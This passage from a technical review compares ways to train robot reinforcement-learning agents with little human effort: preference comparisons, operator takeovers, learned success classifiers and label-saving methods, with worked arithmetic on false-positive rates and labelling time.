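Here $s_\tau$ and $s'_\tau$ are states drawn at random from the new trajectory, $s_v$ and $s'_v$ are states drawn at random from the preferred one, and $k$ measures how similar two states are. Suppose $k$ is 1 for two positions in the same room and 0 otherwise. The preferred trajectory spends half its time in the first room, where the key is, and half beyond the door. A new trajectory that never leaves the first room has a distance of 1 − 2(0.5) + 0.5 = 0.5. One that splits its time like the preferred trajectory has a distance of 0.5 − 2(0.5) + 0.5 = 0. Reducing the distance therefore leads the agent through the door, even though the task gives no reward for going through it.

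Wang and colleagues tested LOPE on a 26-by-36 grid in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. Only reaching the treasure earns a reward. They also tested it on two simulated running robots that earn a reward only beyond a certain distance, and on a four-legged robot that has to learn to walk and then find its way through a maze. LOPE learned faster than the alternatives on every task. PEBBLE never received a reward in the maze. On the grid, LOPE never found the treasure without the pull towards preferred trajectories. With only that pull, it found the treasure but learned slowly.

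The teacher in these experiments knew the route. It ranked trajectories first by how many waypoints they passed, such as the key and the door on the grid or the corners of the maze, and then by speed and economy of movement. The chain of six steps needs few labels because its teacher judges progress in the same way, and a person with a map of the maze could probably do so too. The comparison with PEBBLE isn't quite fair, because LOPE's teacher compares whole trajectories and LOPE's agent also trains on the task's own reward.

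LOPE could take a lot of human labellers' time. Each batch contains 8 new trajectories on the grid, 20 for the running robots and 30 in the maze, so comparing each with all eight favourites takes 64, 160 or 240 comparisons. Wang and colleagues reduce the number as training goes on but don't report a total. At 750 answers an hour, one full batch in the maze would take 19 minutes, and whole trajectories take longer to watch than short clips. Many of these comparisons are unnecessary if the eight favourites are already in order. A person could compare each new trajectory with the worst of the eight first and discard it if it loses. A trajectory that makes the list needs at most four comparisons to place.

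### Taking over from the robot

When a real robot learns by trial and error, somebody usually has to watch it anyway. If that person can also take control, they can steer the robot to a success it would not have reached alone. Each takeover provides a preference without anyone having to review clips, because the person's action is presumably better than the one the policy was about to take.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* uses these preferences to correct how sparse rewards assign credit. If the robot drifts off course while inserting a part and a person brings it back so that the part goes in, the final reward also credits the drift. The method trains a small network on 20 demonstrations to estimate task progress, then looks for a drop in progress shortly before each takeover. If the agent's value estimate is higher for its own action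 than for the person's, the method lowers the values of the steps in that stretch by the difference. It also pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

The paper reports how long training took and the share of robot steps that a person controlled. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the time spent steering.

| Task | Training time | Time spent steering | Success rate |
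|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster handle | 21 min | 4 min | 95% |
| Inserting a block | 30 min | 10 min | 90% |
| Picking up a toy banana | 47 min | 12 min | 95% |
| Moving an eggplant to a plate | 95 min | 35 min | 70% |
| Moving a part between pegs | 122 min | 58 min | 62.5% |
| Average | 63 min | 24 min | 82.5% |
| Average for HIL-SERL, an earlier intervention method | 81 min | 40 min | 58% |

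Training time measures human effort more fairly, because the operator has to watch even when the robot is doing well. It averages 63 minutes, which is long enough for about 790 comparisons of short clips. The 20 demonstrations per task take additional time.

*OHP-RL* also starts from a few successful demonstrations and treats takeovers as preferences, giving them more weight in states where the person's action still looks better than the policy's. A robot arm trained this way pressed a bell in every test, pushed a ball to its target in 70% of tests and moved a sandbag in 68%. With HIL-SERL, the success rates were 98%, 36% and 16%. The paper plots how often people intervened but doesn't report how many hours they spent, so the human effort can't be compared with the figures in the table.

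Preferences alone were not enough in these experiments. When the researchers removed the part of training that uses the task's success reward, success on the bell fell from 100% to 34%. Much of the value of a takeover also seems to come from the progress it makes on the task. In one test on the sandbag task, the operator only moved the arm away from danger instead of towards the goal, and success fell from 68% to 52%. Under the same change, a method that relies more on copying the operator fell from 66% to 30%.

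### How to divide an hour between demonstrating and labelling

Suppose someone has one hour to train a robot that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and they can judge only whether an attempt succeeded. Comparing two attempts is then informative only if one succeeded and the other failed. If each clip shows how an attempt ended, an hour of labelling gives 750 comparisons, of which about 1.5 are informative. If ten minutes of demonstrations first raise the success rate to 10%, which is how often Torne and colleagues' robot folded shorts after imitation alone, the remaining 50 minutes give 625 comparisons, of which about 112 are informative.

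Another 20 minutes of demonstrations would leave time for only 375 comparisons. The success rate would then have to rise from 10% to about 18% to yield the same 112 informative ones. The first few demonstrations are therefore worth far more than the same time spent labelling, but the advantage soon shrinks. The Atari results are consistent with this, since half the demonstrations were about as good as all of them. For Montezuma's Revenge, half the set is ten minutes of play, while even the smallest label budget takes an hour and a half.

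For a hard-exploration task, a sensible plan is to spend the first ten minutes or so of the hour recording two or three complete successes, then let the agent copy them and check whether it ever reaches the goal. If it does, the rest of the hour should go to labelling, supplemented by automatic labels that rank the demonstrations above the agent's early attempts. If it doesn't, more demonstrations should come first. Demonstrations need a larger share of the hour on long tasks; a single episode of Qbert took the expert about 17 minutes. If a person has to supervise a real robot anyway, their takeovers can replace some of the labelling.

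The hour should go entirely to labelling if the untrained agent already succeeds now and then and the available demonstrator isn't very good, as in Enduro. The same applies if nobody can perform the task but people can tell which failures came closer, though they should then rank whole attempts instead of short clips. An hour of labelling may also cost less than an hour of demonstrating. Ibarz and colleagues needed an expert player for the demonstrations, but they used contractors to compare clips, since the contractors only had to judge what they saw.

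## Can success-or-failure labels replace comparisons?

Instead of comparing clips, people can label successes, and a classifier trained on those labels can supply the reward. When success is rare, a success label provides about as much information per clip watched as a comparison, so switching formats doesn't by itself reduce the labelling work. The advantage of success labels is that the successes don't have to come from the agent. For a door-opening task, a person can open the door by hand and photograph it, whereas an agent that succeeds once in a thousand runs would need about 80,000 runs to produce 80 successes.

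### How a classifier becomes a reward

A success classifier takes a state s, usually a camera image, and outputs the probability that it shows success. The agent could receive a reward of 1 whenever this probability passes a threshold, but that reward would be as sparse as the original one. Another option is the logarithm of the probability:

$$r(s) = \ln p(\text{success} \mid s)$$

This gives −6.9 for a probability of 0.001, −4.6 for 0.01, −2.3 for 0.1 and 0 for certainty. Each tenfold rise in probability adds 2.3 to the reward, so the reward can increase long before the agent succeeds. If the classifier gives a slightly open door a higher probability than a shut one, the reward also guides the agent towards the goal. That partly answers the PEBBLE researchers' objection that a classifier teaches an agent little about how to reach its goal. Taking the logarithm doesn't help if the classifier's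 output jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at the last moment, as the outputs of neural networks often do.

The bigger problem is a classifier that stays fixed while the agent learns. Suppose the classifier recognises an open door by the dark gap beside the frame, and the gripper casts a similar shadow when it hovers in one particular spot, which none of the training images show. The agent tries thousands of positions, eventually hits that spot and gets a reward, and the learning algorithm makes the behaviour more frequent. A false negative, where the classifier rejects a real success, isn't reinforced this way because the agent gets no reward that time.

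### Success images plus a few questions

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, found that an agent can exploit a fixed classifier unless its failure examples cover the whole range of possible states. Nobody can collect such a set in advance, so their method builds one during training:

1. A person supplies images of successful outcomes, such as a book standing in a gap on a shelf. Nobody has to demonstrate the task or collect failures.
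2. The robot acts and stores every state it visits. The classifier trains on the success images as successes and on a sample of the stored states as failures, without anyone checking them.
3. The agent trains on the classifier's estimate of ln p(success | s), using the same learning algorithm as PEBBLE.
4. At fixed intervals, the person sees the one state since the last query that the classifier rates most likely to be a success. If the person confirms it, it joins the success images. If not, nothing changes, because the state already counts as a failure.

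A state that the classifier wrongly labels a success stops earning the agent reward under this method. The more often the agent visits that state, the more often it appears among the failure examples, and the lower its score falls.

The second step also labels the agent's real successes as failures, but successful states still get a higher reward than failed ones. Suppose a simple classifier trains on 100 success images and 100 images of the agent's states, 50 of which show the book on the shelf. Of the 150 images that show a shelved book, 100 are labelled as successes, so the classifier's best estimate for such an image is 0.67. Its best estimate for a failed state is still 0.

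The actual classifier also takes the agent's action a into account:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s)}}{e^{f(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability density that the current policy gives to action a in state s, and f(s) is the agent's reward. Including π keeps the score of a good action from falling as the agent chooses it more often, and lets f approach the log-probability of success. Success images come without actions, so the method samples an action for each one from the current policy.

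Singh and colleagues first requested labels for the states where the classifier was least certain, as is usual in active learning, but got poor results. Only states that the classifier accepts as successes can be false positives, so it makes sense to label those instead.

The experiments used a real robot arm with only camera images as input. The table compares the method with versions that use only the queries, only the agent's own states as failures, or a fixed classifier. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

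| Task | Success images | Queries | Robot time | Full method | Queries only | Own states only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 80 | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 80 | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 80 | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The fixed classifier failed every time, and neither remedy was reliable on its own. With only the agent's own states, the classifier has the same 80 successes throughout and can easily overfit them. An earlier version of that approach needed tens of thousands of success images. Using only the queries ignores more than 99% of what the robot saw.

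Counting the images, each task took 105 to 155 labels. Singh and colleagues contrast their 50 to 75 queries, which leave out the 80 images, with the roughly one thousand that Christiano and colleagues used. They argue that comparisons are hardest to give early on, when all trajectories may look equally bad. PEBBLE also used only 50 comparisons to train an agent to swing up a pole on a cart, though that agent didn't have to learn from images.

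The tasks also made exploration fairly easy. The arm began with the book in its gripper, or with the cloth already hanging over the box. In a simulated door task, the arm had a hook for a hand and the door started shut in only half the runs. Even so, agents trained on the true sparse reward failed in nearly all their runs on the door task, while the full method, starting with ten success images, succeeded almost every time.

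A learned classifier can beat the reward it imitates, probably because it is smoother. Singh and colleagues trained their classifier on blends of two images with blended labels, so a mix of 30% success image and 70% failed image had a label of 0.3. This made the output rise gradually towards the goal. Blending helped greatly with opening the door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt the pushing task.

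### How many false positives are too many?

An error rate that sounds small can swamp a rare success. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the classifier accepts a share t of successes and a share f of failures, the proportion of accepted clips that are real successes is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose one clip in 1,000 is a success (p = 0.001), and the classifier accepts every success (t = 1) and 1% of failures (f = 0.01). Out of 100,000 clips, it accepts all 100 successes and 999 of the 99,900 failures. Only 9% of the 1,099 accepted clips are real successes, so the agent receives about ten false rewards for every true one.

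| Success rate p | Precision at a 5% false-positive rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Demonstrations that lift the success rate from 0.1% to 10% therefore do as much for precision as a hundredfold cut in the false-positive rate.

Showing with 95% confidence that the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1% requires testing it on about 3,000 failures if it rejects them all, because 0.999ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n is about 3,000. If it wrongly accepts one, the test requires about 4,700.

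These 3,000 labels take almost no human effort, because a clip that the classifier rejects can't be a false positive, so a person only needs to check the clips it accepts. At a success rate of 0.001, 3,000 attempts contain about three successes, so there are about three clips to check if the classifier makes no mistakes. Running the robot takes much longer, since 3,000 attempts at ten seconds each take more than eight hours. Using 3,000 frames from a few videos wouldn't be an adequate substitute, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

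Successes are scarce. We can show with the same confidence that the classifier misses fewer than 10% of them only if it recognises 29 out of 29. The agent would need about 29,000 attempts to produce that many, so a person would have to stage or demonstrate them. Near misses, such as a door that is unlatched but not open, are almost as scarce because random behaviour rarely gets that far.

#### Why the test expires

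The false-positive rate depends on the agent's behaviour as much as on the classifier. Suppose one random failure in 2,000 fools the classifier. That rate of 0.05% meets the 0.1% standard, and a test on 3,000 random failures has a 22% chance of including no such case. But if the position that fools the classifier is easier to reach than the open door, training will lead the agent there, and the classifier will then accept nearly every failure. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models failed in a similar way in Atari. The test therefore has to use failures from the current policy and be repeated after each round of training. Asking a person to label the top-rated state at regular intervals, as Singh and colleagues do, is a way to repeat it with few labels.

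In experiments, false positives do more harm than false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) flipped rewards at random and found that performance fell sharply as the false-positive rate rose, but much less as the false-negative rate rose. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) simulated a faulty reward model for agents that follow instructions. False positives slowed learning so much that the agents did better without the model.

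Random flips do less harm than a trained classifier's errors. They affect all failures equally, so they add noise to the reward but don't give any kind of failure a higher average reward than another. A trained classifier makes the same mistakes in the same states every time, so an agent can learn to reach the states where failure is wrongly rewarded.

### Classifiers from five demonstrations

In *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations*, Mohtasib, Ghalamzan E. and colleagues (2021) trained one classifier for each of 15 tasks, using five demonstrations per task. In the five kitchen tasks, a person moved the robot's hands through the task and touched a sensor on its head when the task was done. Every image before the touch counted as a failure and every image after it as a success, so five touches labelled between 1,000 and 1,800 images.

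They tested the classifiers against new backgrounds and distracting objects. A plain image network correctly classified 82.4% of the kitchen images and 90.3% of the images from ten tasks in a second dataset. Their best network reached 97.3% and 95.5%. It was also trained to estimate how much of the task is complete and to find features that look alike in the training and test conditions. Doubling the demonstrations to ten improved the results only slightly.

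Accuracy doesn't show the false-positive rate. True-negative rates normally would, but the averages of those listed by Mohtasib and colleagues match the paper's precision figures to the last digit, so they appear to be mislabelled precisions. The number of test images implies that, in the kitchen tasks, the best classifier labelled 2 of 917 failures as successes (0.2%) and missed 34 of 430 successes. On one-handed pushing, the worst task in the second dataset, it labelled about 12 of 301 failures as successes (4%).

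Those are good results for five demonstrations. But at a success rate of 0.001, even the kitchen classifier would be correct on only about 30% of the images it accepted, and the pushing classifier on about 2%. The failure images also came from people who were performing the task properly but hadn't finished. Mohtasib and colleagues didn't use these classifiers to train a robot, so nobody knows how accurate they would be on an agent that fails in stranger ways.

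### Success detectors on real robots

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) did train robots on classifiers of this kind. Their system, HIL-SERL, is the earlier intervention method that the takeover experiments used as a baseline. For each new task, an operator steers the robot through about ten trajectories and presses a button when the task is complete. This yields roughly 200 success images and 1,000 failure images in five minutes. The operator then records more examples of any cases the classifier gets wrong. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 95% to 99%.

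The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations and takes over from the robot when it goes wrong, which happens less often as it improves. The only reward is a 1 when the classifier detects success. The robots reached a 100% success rate on every task, including inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. Imitation learning with a similar amount of human data averaged 49.7%.

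Singh and colleagues' fixed classifier failed on all three of their real-robot tasks. Luo and colleagues didn't directly test why theirs worked, but the demonstrations and corrections are a likely reason. They bring the robot to real successes early, when an error rate of a few percent does little damage, and the operator can pull the arm away from a position that the classifier wrongly labels a success. The camera images are also cropped to the relevant area, which leaves fewer irrelevant details to exploit. Fitting a timing belt, where imitation succeeded only 2% of the time, was the exception among the training times at six hours. That fits this explanation, though the task was also one of the most intricate.

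For one task, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, Luo and colleagues had a person label the outcome of each attempt instead of using a classifier. The robot took 10,000 steps in attempts of 20 steps each, so the task needed about 500 success-or-failure labels, plus 30 demonstrations. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used a human operator, who labelled 160 attempts for each of two training methods. The robot started with 20 demonstrations of each of nine other tasks but had never succeeded at the new one.

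Later systems are designed to need even fewer labels. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) keeps HIL-SERL's training and corrections but replaces the operator's success key with a detector that needs three videos of successes per task. On closing a drawer, picking up an apple and stacking a cube, success rates rose steadily while interventions became rarer. Demonstrations have been harder to eliminate. *ReF-HIL* (2026) is designed to make better use of the operator's corrections, but it still starts each of its five tasks with 20 demonstrations.

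### Reward models that need no new labels

A model trained on enough robot videos might judge a new task from a written instruction alone. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 45,072 scored robot videos. It scores a whole attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete).

Most robot datasets contain only successes, so the researchers made failures from them. They cut successful videos short or kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counted as a failure when the instruction was changed to "clean the pot". Without these artificial failures, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

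They then used the full model to improve a pretrained policy on two tasks with a real robot arm, and compared the results with those from a person labelling every attempt as a success or failure. The success rate for moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50% with the model and to 75% with the person. For opening a drawer, it rose from 10% to 80% with the model and to 90% with the person. Each run lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 per attempt, so the person gave at least 86 labels per task. Each result comes from only 20 test trials, so the gap on the drawer task is two trials.

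Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a competing reward model on more than a million trajectories. It outputs progress and success for every frame. When they used it to train a robot, people only had to reset the scene. In under 45 minutes, it raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% on a simple task, compared with 55% for a RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70% with their model and 20% with the RoboReward model. The RoboReward model often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, and the policy learned to repeat the mistake.

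Near misses cause similar trouble. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, a RoboReward detector couldn't reliably distinguish near-successes from successes, and the robot's success rate didn't improve reliably. *VLAW* (2026) found that a detector gave too many false positives when it answered with a plain yes or no, and far fewer when an attempt counted as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. A stricter threshold misses more successes, but missing a success usually does less harm than accepting a failure.

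Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, measured how well such a detector transfers. After training on 52,598 episodes, the detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 95.2% on a familiar robot and 78.2% in laboratories absent from its training data. If it is equally accurate on successes and failures, and the robot succeeds one time in ten, about 69% of the attempts it labels successes would be real successes on the familiar robot, and 28% in the new laboratories. Its probability estimates were also less reliable in the new laboratories. Chen didn't use the detector to train a robot.

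The table shows what people must provide for a new task under each approach. The starting point matters as much as the number of labels, because most of these robots could already do something useful.

| Approach | Starting point | Human input for a new task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Untrained policy | 80 success images, 25 to 75 success labels | 100% on three tasks |
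| HIL-SERL | Demonstrations | About 10 labelled trajectories, 20 to 30 demonstrations, corrections | 100% |
| HIL-SERL, Jenga | Demonstrations | About 500 success labels, 30 demonstrations | 100% |
| Person labelling every attempt, in the RoboReward test | Pretrained policy, 5% and 10% | At least 86 success labels | 75% and 90% |
| RoboReward | Pretrained policy, 5% and 10% | None | 50% and 80% |
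| Robometer | Pretrained policy, 20% | None | 85% and 70% |

The answer "none" omits the labels needed to check a general model on a new task. Someone still has to label some attempts to find out whether the model is right, and the false-positive arithmetic applies to it as much as to a model trained on ten trajectories.

### When comparisons are still better

Success labels suit tasks where one image can show whether the robot succeeded, someone can produce a few dozen examples of success, and the robot sometimes reaches the goal. Otherwise, comparisons often work better.

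Comparisons can help when a robot never succeeds but fails in visibly different ways. A classifier trained on images of open doors may give every distant gripper position almost the same score, whereas a person can rank those positions immediately. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that, in simulation, policies learned much more slowly from a learned success reward than from a learned progress score, although the labels for both came from the simulator. Comparisons are one way to get information about progress without asking people to score it numerically.

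Robometer gives more direct evidence. Progress is easy to label in a successful video, where it can rise from 0 to 1, but hard to label in a failed one, where the robot may lift a cup and drop it again. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues therefore added comparisons, such as a success against a failure at the same task, or a video against a partly rewound copy. A program generated these comparisons, so they required no extra human labels. The researchers then measured how well the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in new settings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A model trained on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and including failed trajectories in those comparisons raised it to 0.64.

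Comparisons also work when success isn't a yes-or-no matter. A person who labelled 200 robot videos for Chen found 65 too ambiguous to call a success or a failure. Someone who can't say whether either of two attempts at folding a shirt succeeded may still see that one is neater. Comparisons remain useful once a robot nearly always succeeds. At a 95% success rate, about 90% of pairs show two successes, so the robot can no longer learn much from success labels, but people can still prefer the faster or gentler attempt.

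## Which methods reduce the number of labels, and by how much?

Demonstrations, takeovers and success images replace comparisons with another kind of human work. Other methods keep the comparisons but try to use fewer, either by choosing better questions or by drawing on earlier tasks, unlabelled experience or a model trained on images and text from the internet.

Most of these methods build on PEBBLE or use it as the baseline, usually with a scripted teacher whose labels come from a dense reward. Some papers measure the saving in labels by showing the same performance with fewer of them. Others show better performance with the same number, which doesn't show how many labels the method would save.

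### Choosing better pairs

Many random pairs barely improve a reward model, because it could already predict which option people would prefer. The usual remedy is to have people compare the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. RUNE also uses disagreement between reward models, but as an exploration bonus.

The results for this rule are mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that it performed worse than random choice on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found no advantage over random choice in Atari. In the B-Pref experiments, it produced better agents on the four-legged robot. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) found that, compared with random choice, it clearly helped on Drawer Open, a simulated robot-arm task, but made no difference on several other robot-arm tasks.

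One problem is that people can't always answer the selected questions. Hejna and Sadigh found that pairs with high disagreement often looked identical to people, for example when they differed only slightly in the robot's joint positions. A scripted teacher can easily answer these questions because it only compares total rewards. In their human experiments on the robot arm, Hejna and Sadigh therefore chose half the pairs at random and let people skip questions, though skipped questions still counted towards the label budget.

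In a sparse task, no selection rule can find a success that isn't in the agent's experience. When successes do exist, the number of candidate pairs limits the gain. Suppose the rule chooses each comparison from ten random pairs, as Hejna and Sadigh did. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 0.2% of random pairs are informative, so even a perfect rule could raise the share only to about 2%, or 14 of 700 comparisons instead of 1.4. A larger pool of candidates would raise this limit, but the reward models' predictions would also have to differ on the informative pairs. They may differ when a pair contains an unfamiliar success, but they may also differ when it contains a robot arm in an unfamiliar position.

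### Getting several orderings from one answer

If a person prefers clip B to clip A and clip C to clip B, we can infer that they prefer C to A without asking. Hwang, Lee and colleagues use this to get extra comparisons in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method, SeqRank, shows a person one new clip at a time next to an earlier one. In the better of its two versions, the earlier clip is the best so far.

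The yield is easy to work out. The nth clip in a random sequence has a 1/n chance of being the best so far. If it is, it beats all n − 1 earlier clips, so one answer gives n − 1 orderings. If it isn't, the answer gives only one. The expected number is

$$\frac{1}{n}(n-1) + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) = 2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

which approaches two orderings per answer in a long sequence. After ten answers the average is 1.6, and after 100 it is 1.9. In the other version, which compares each new clip with the previous one, the average approaches 1.39.

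Hwang and colleagues tested SeqRank with a scripted teacher on five locomotion tasks and six manipulation tasks, with budgets of 200 to 40,000 answers. With the same number of answers, comparing each clip with the best so far gave 29% more reward on the locomotion tasks and a 25% higher success rate on the manipulation tasks than ordinary pairs. On Drawer Open, for example, it raised the success rate with 20,000 answers from 65% to 90%. Comparing each clip with the previous one raised the manipulation success rate by only 1.2%. The experiments compared performance at equal budgets, and the extra orderings the method infers overlap with those already known, so these results don't show that it halves the number of labels needed.

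People also seem to like comparing each new clip with the best one. Thirty-five people trained a simulated running robot, five from scratch with 200 answers each and the rest by fine-tuning a model with 20. In the runs from scratch, comparison with the best clip beat ordinary pairs by 47.7%. Its average satisfaction score was 3.93 out of 5, compared with 2.20 for ordinary pairs. The person has to watch only one new clip per answer because they already know the other.

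However, one mistaken label can produce many false orderings. Suppose the sequence contains 50 clips and a person accidentally prefers an ordinary 51st clip to the best so far. The method then ranks the new clip above all 50, and about half of those orderings are false. The simulations didn't measure this effect because their scripted teacher made no mistakes.

SeqRank's calculation also assumes that there are no ties, which is wrong for a sparse task. Suppose instead that people can report ties, the success rate is 0.1%, and one sequence runs through 700 answers. Once a success appears, later clips are compared with it, and every failure among them gives an informative comparison. The sequence gives about 197 informative comparisons on average, compared with 1.4 from 700 ordinary pairs. But its 701 clips contain only 0.7 successes on average, while the 1,400 clips in the ordinary pairs contain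 1.4. The method mostly compares the same success with different failures, and the results on rare events suggest that the number of distinct successes matters more, so the count of informative comparisons greatly overstates the gain.

### Borrowing from earlier tasks

A person who has watched a robot open windows and drawers needs little explanation of what it means to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh train a reward model on earlier tasks so that it can adapt to a new one after a few answers. They use a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for starting weights ψ that minimise

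$$\sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\big)$$

Here D_i contains the comparisons from earlier task i, L is the usual preference loss, and α is the size of a training step. The formula measures the loss on each task after one training step. The best starting weights are therefore those that reach a low loss after a little training, even if they don't predict preferences accurately before it.

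The reward model adapts from these starting weights to people's answers to questions about the new task. After each new batch of answers, it resets to the starting weights and adapts again to all the answers so far. A version that continued from its latest weights did worse.

Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on ten tasks from the Meta-world suite and tested on six others. They used 200 comparisons each for Window Close and Door Close, 500 each for Door Unlock and Button Press, 1,000 for Drawer Open and 2,500 for Sweep Into. Their method's final performance matched that of an agent trained on the true reward on every test task except Button Press. PEBBLE did not learn a useful policy with the same numbers of comparisons. Even with 20 times as many, it did no better than their method, which is the basis for the claimed twentyfold saving.

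The size of the saving depends on how many comparisons PEBBLE needs, though. In the experiments that introduced the exploration bonus RUNE, PEBBLE without the bonus reached success rates of 94% on Drawer Open and 80% on Sweep Into with 5,000 comparisons. Against that baseline, the saving would be fivefold on Drawer Open and twofold on Sweep Into, although the clips in the RUNE experiments were twice as long.

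#### The cost of the earlier labels

The saving also excludes the labels for the ten earlier tasks. Each task had 25 variations, with 6,000 scripted comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. A person labelling 750 comparisons an hour would need 2,000 hours. If people had to label the earlier tasks too, the method would reduce the total number of labels only after about 32 new tasks, assuming each saved 47,500 comparisons, as Sweep Into did. In simulation, these labels take almost no effort because the earlier tasks already have rewards.

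#### How similar were the tasks?

The earlier and later tasks shared a simulated robot arm and a set of everyday objects to push, press and open. The pre-training data also included runs by expert policies, so it contained successful behaviour for every earlier task. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better than a pre-trained one if the new task is too different from the earlier ones.

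In one experiment that comes close to a sparse task, a point has to get past a barrier to reach a goal, where it gets a reward of 3. With 200 scripted comparisons, the method nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward, while a method that learned from 200 examples of success failed. But the earlier tasks had the same barrier with different goals behind it, so the reward model had already learned how to get past it. The teacher's reward also rose as the point approached first the crossing and then the goal, so the teacher could rank failed attempts.

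Pre-training a reward model on other tasks can also mislead the agent. In Door Close, the arm can shut the door by slamming into it, which is why PEBBLE made some progress with human labels. The pre-trained reward model instead encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first.

#### Results with people

One expert user trained agents with Hejna and Sadigh's method on four tasks with far smaller budgets: 36 comparisons for moving a point, 48 for reaching with a simple arm, 64 for Window Close and 100 for Door Close. PEBBLE couldn't solve Window Close with 64 comparisons. Near the end of training, Hejna and Sadigh's method showed the user a closed window and an open one to compare, while PEBBLE showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. Pre-training had made the comparisons more informative because the agent handled the window earlier.

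The user trained four agents at once, two with each method, and answered all 256 of their questions about Window Close in about 45 minutes. That is about 340 answers an hour, including time spent waiting for the agents to train.

With so few answers, mistakes can badly hurt performance. Four users each gave 48 answers for the reaching task, and performance began to fall once fewer than 75% of the answers agreed with the true reward. The results on a physical arm are also less impressive than the twentyfold saving suggests. Hejna and Sadigh trained policies in simulation with scripted labels and transferred them to the arm. The arm stopped about 6 cm from its target on the reaching tasks, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE, but they had defined success as coming within 2.5 cm.

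### Learning from unlabelled experience

An agent typically produces hundreds of times as much experience as people label. A reward model can use the unlabelled experience to learn what the agent's actions do and which situations are similar, even though that experience contains no preferences.

#### Predicting what happens next

An ordinary reward model learns only from labelled clips. REED, introduced by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, also trains the network on every step in the agent's memory. For each step, the network compresses the current state and action into a list of numbers and predicts the corresponding numbers for the next state. The reward is a weighted sum of the same list. If two different movements both turn a door handle, the network can learn from unlabelled experience that they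 have similar outcomes, so a label for one also affects the reward predicted for the other.

Metcalf and colleagues claim that 50 comparisons with REED are as good as 500 with existing methods on three simulated locomotion tasks. The table gives their average scores over ten runs with a scripted teacher. A score of 1 means the agent earned the same average reward during training as an agent trained on the true reward. REED's two versions differ in how they score the predictions.

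| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED (distillation), 50 labels | REED (contrastive), 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The distillation version reduces the number of labels roughly tenfold, but only the Quadruped-walk result fully supports that figure. On that task, Meta-Reward-Net, a competing method that also uses the policy's performance to update the reward model, scored 0.83 with 50 labels.

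REED's results on manipulation are weaker. The distillation version collapsed on both robot-arm tasks in the main comparison. The contrastive version scored 0.49 on Button Press and 0.21 on Sweep Into with 2,500 comparisons, while PEBBLE scored 0.66 and 0.28 with 10,000. REED therefore saved less than three quarters of the labels on these tasks, which resemble opening a door more than running does.

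#### Assuming that random behaviour is bad

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) describes a simpler method, SDP, which records 50,000 steps of random behaviour and gives each step the lowest possible reward, without human labels. The reward model trains on these steps first. The agent then trains on them and acts for a while before people label anything, so that the first behaviour they label isn't just more random behaviour.

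Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four preference-learning methods on nine simulated tasks. With equal label budgets and a scripted teacher, SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and made no significant difference in the other 13. The poor data that SDP uses could also come from a related task. When the task was opening a door, data from a half-trained agent opening a drawer helped about as much as data from the door task itself.

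SDP is one of the few methods whose assumption, that random behaviour earns the lowest reward, fits a sparse task particularly well. If an untrained robot opens a door in one run out of a thousand, the assumption is true of nearly all its random behaviour. SDP can then teach the network this without people having to report hundreds of ties. But it adds no successful runs, and it also gives the lowest reward to a random run in which the gripper happens to touch the handle, which people's later answers have to correct.

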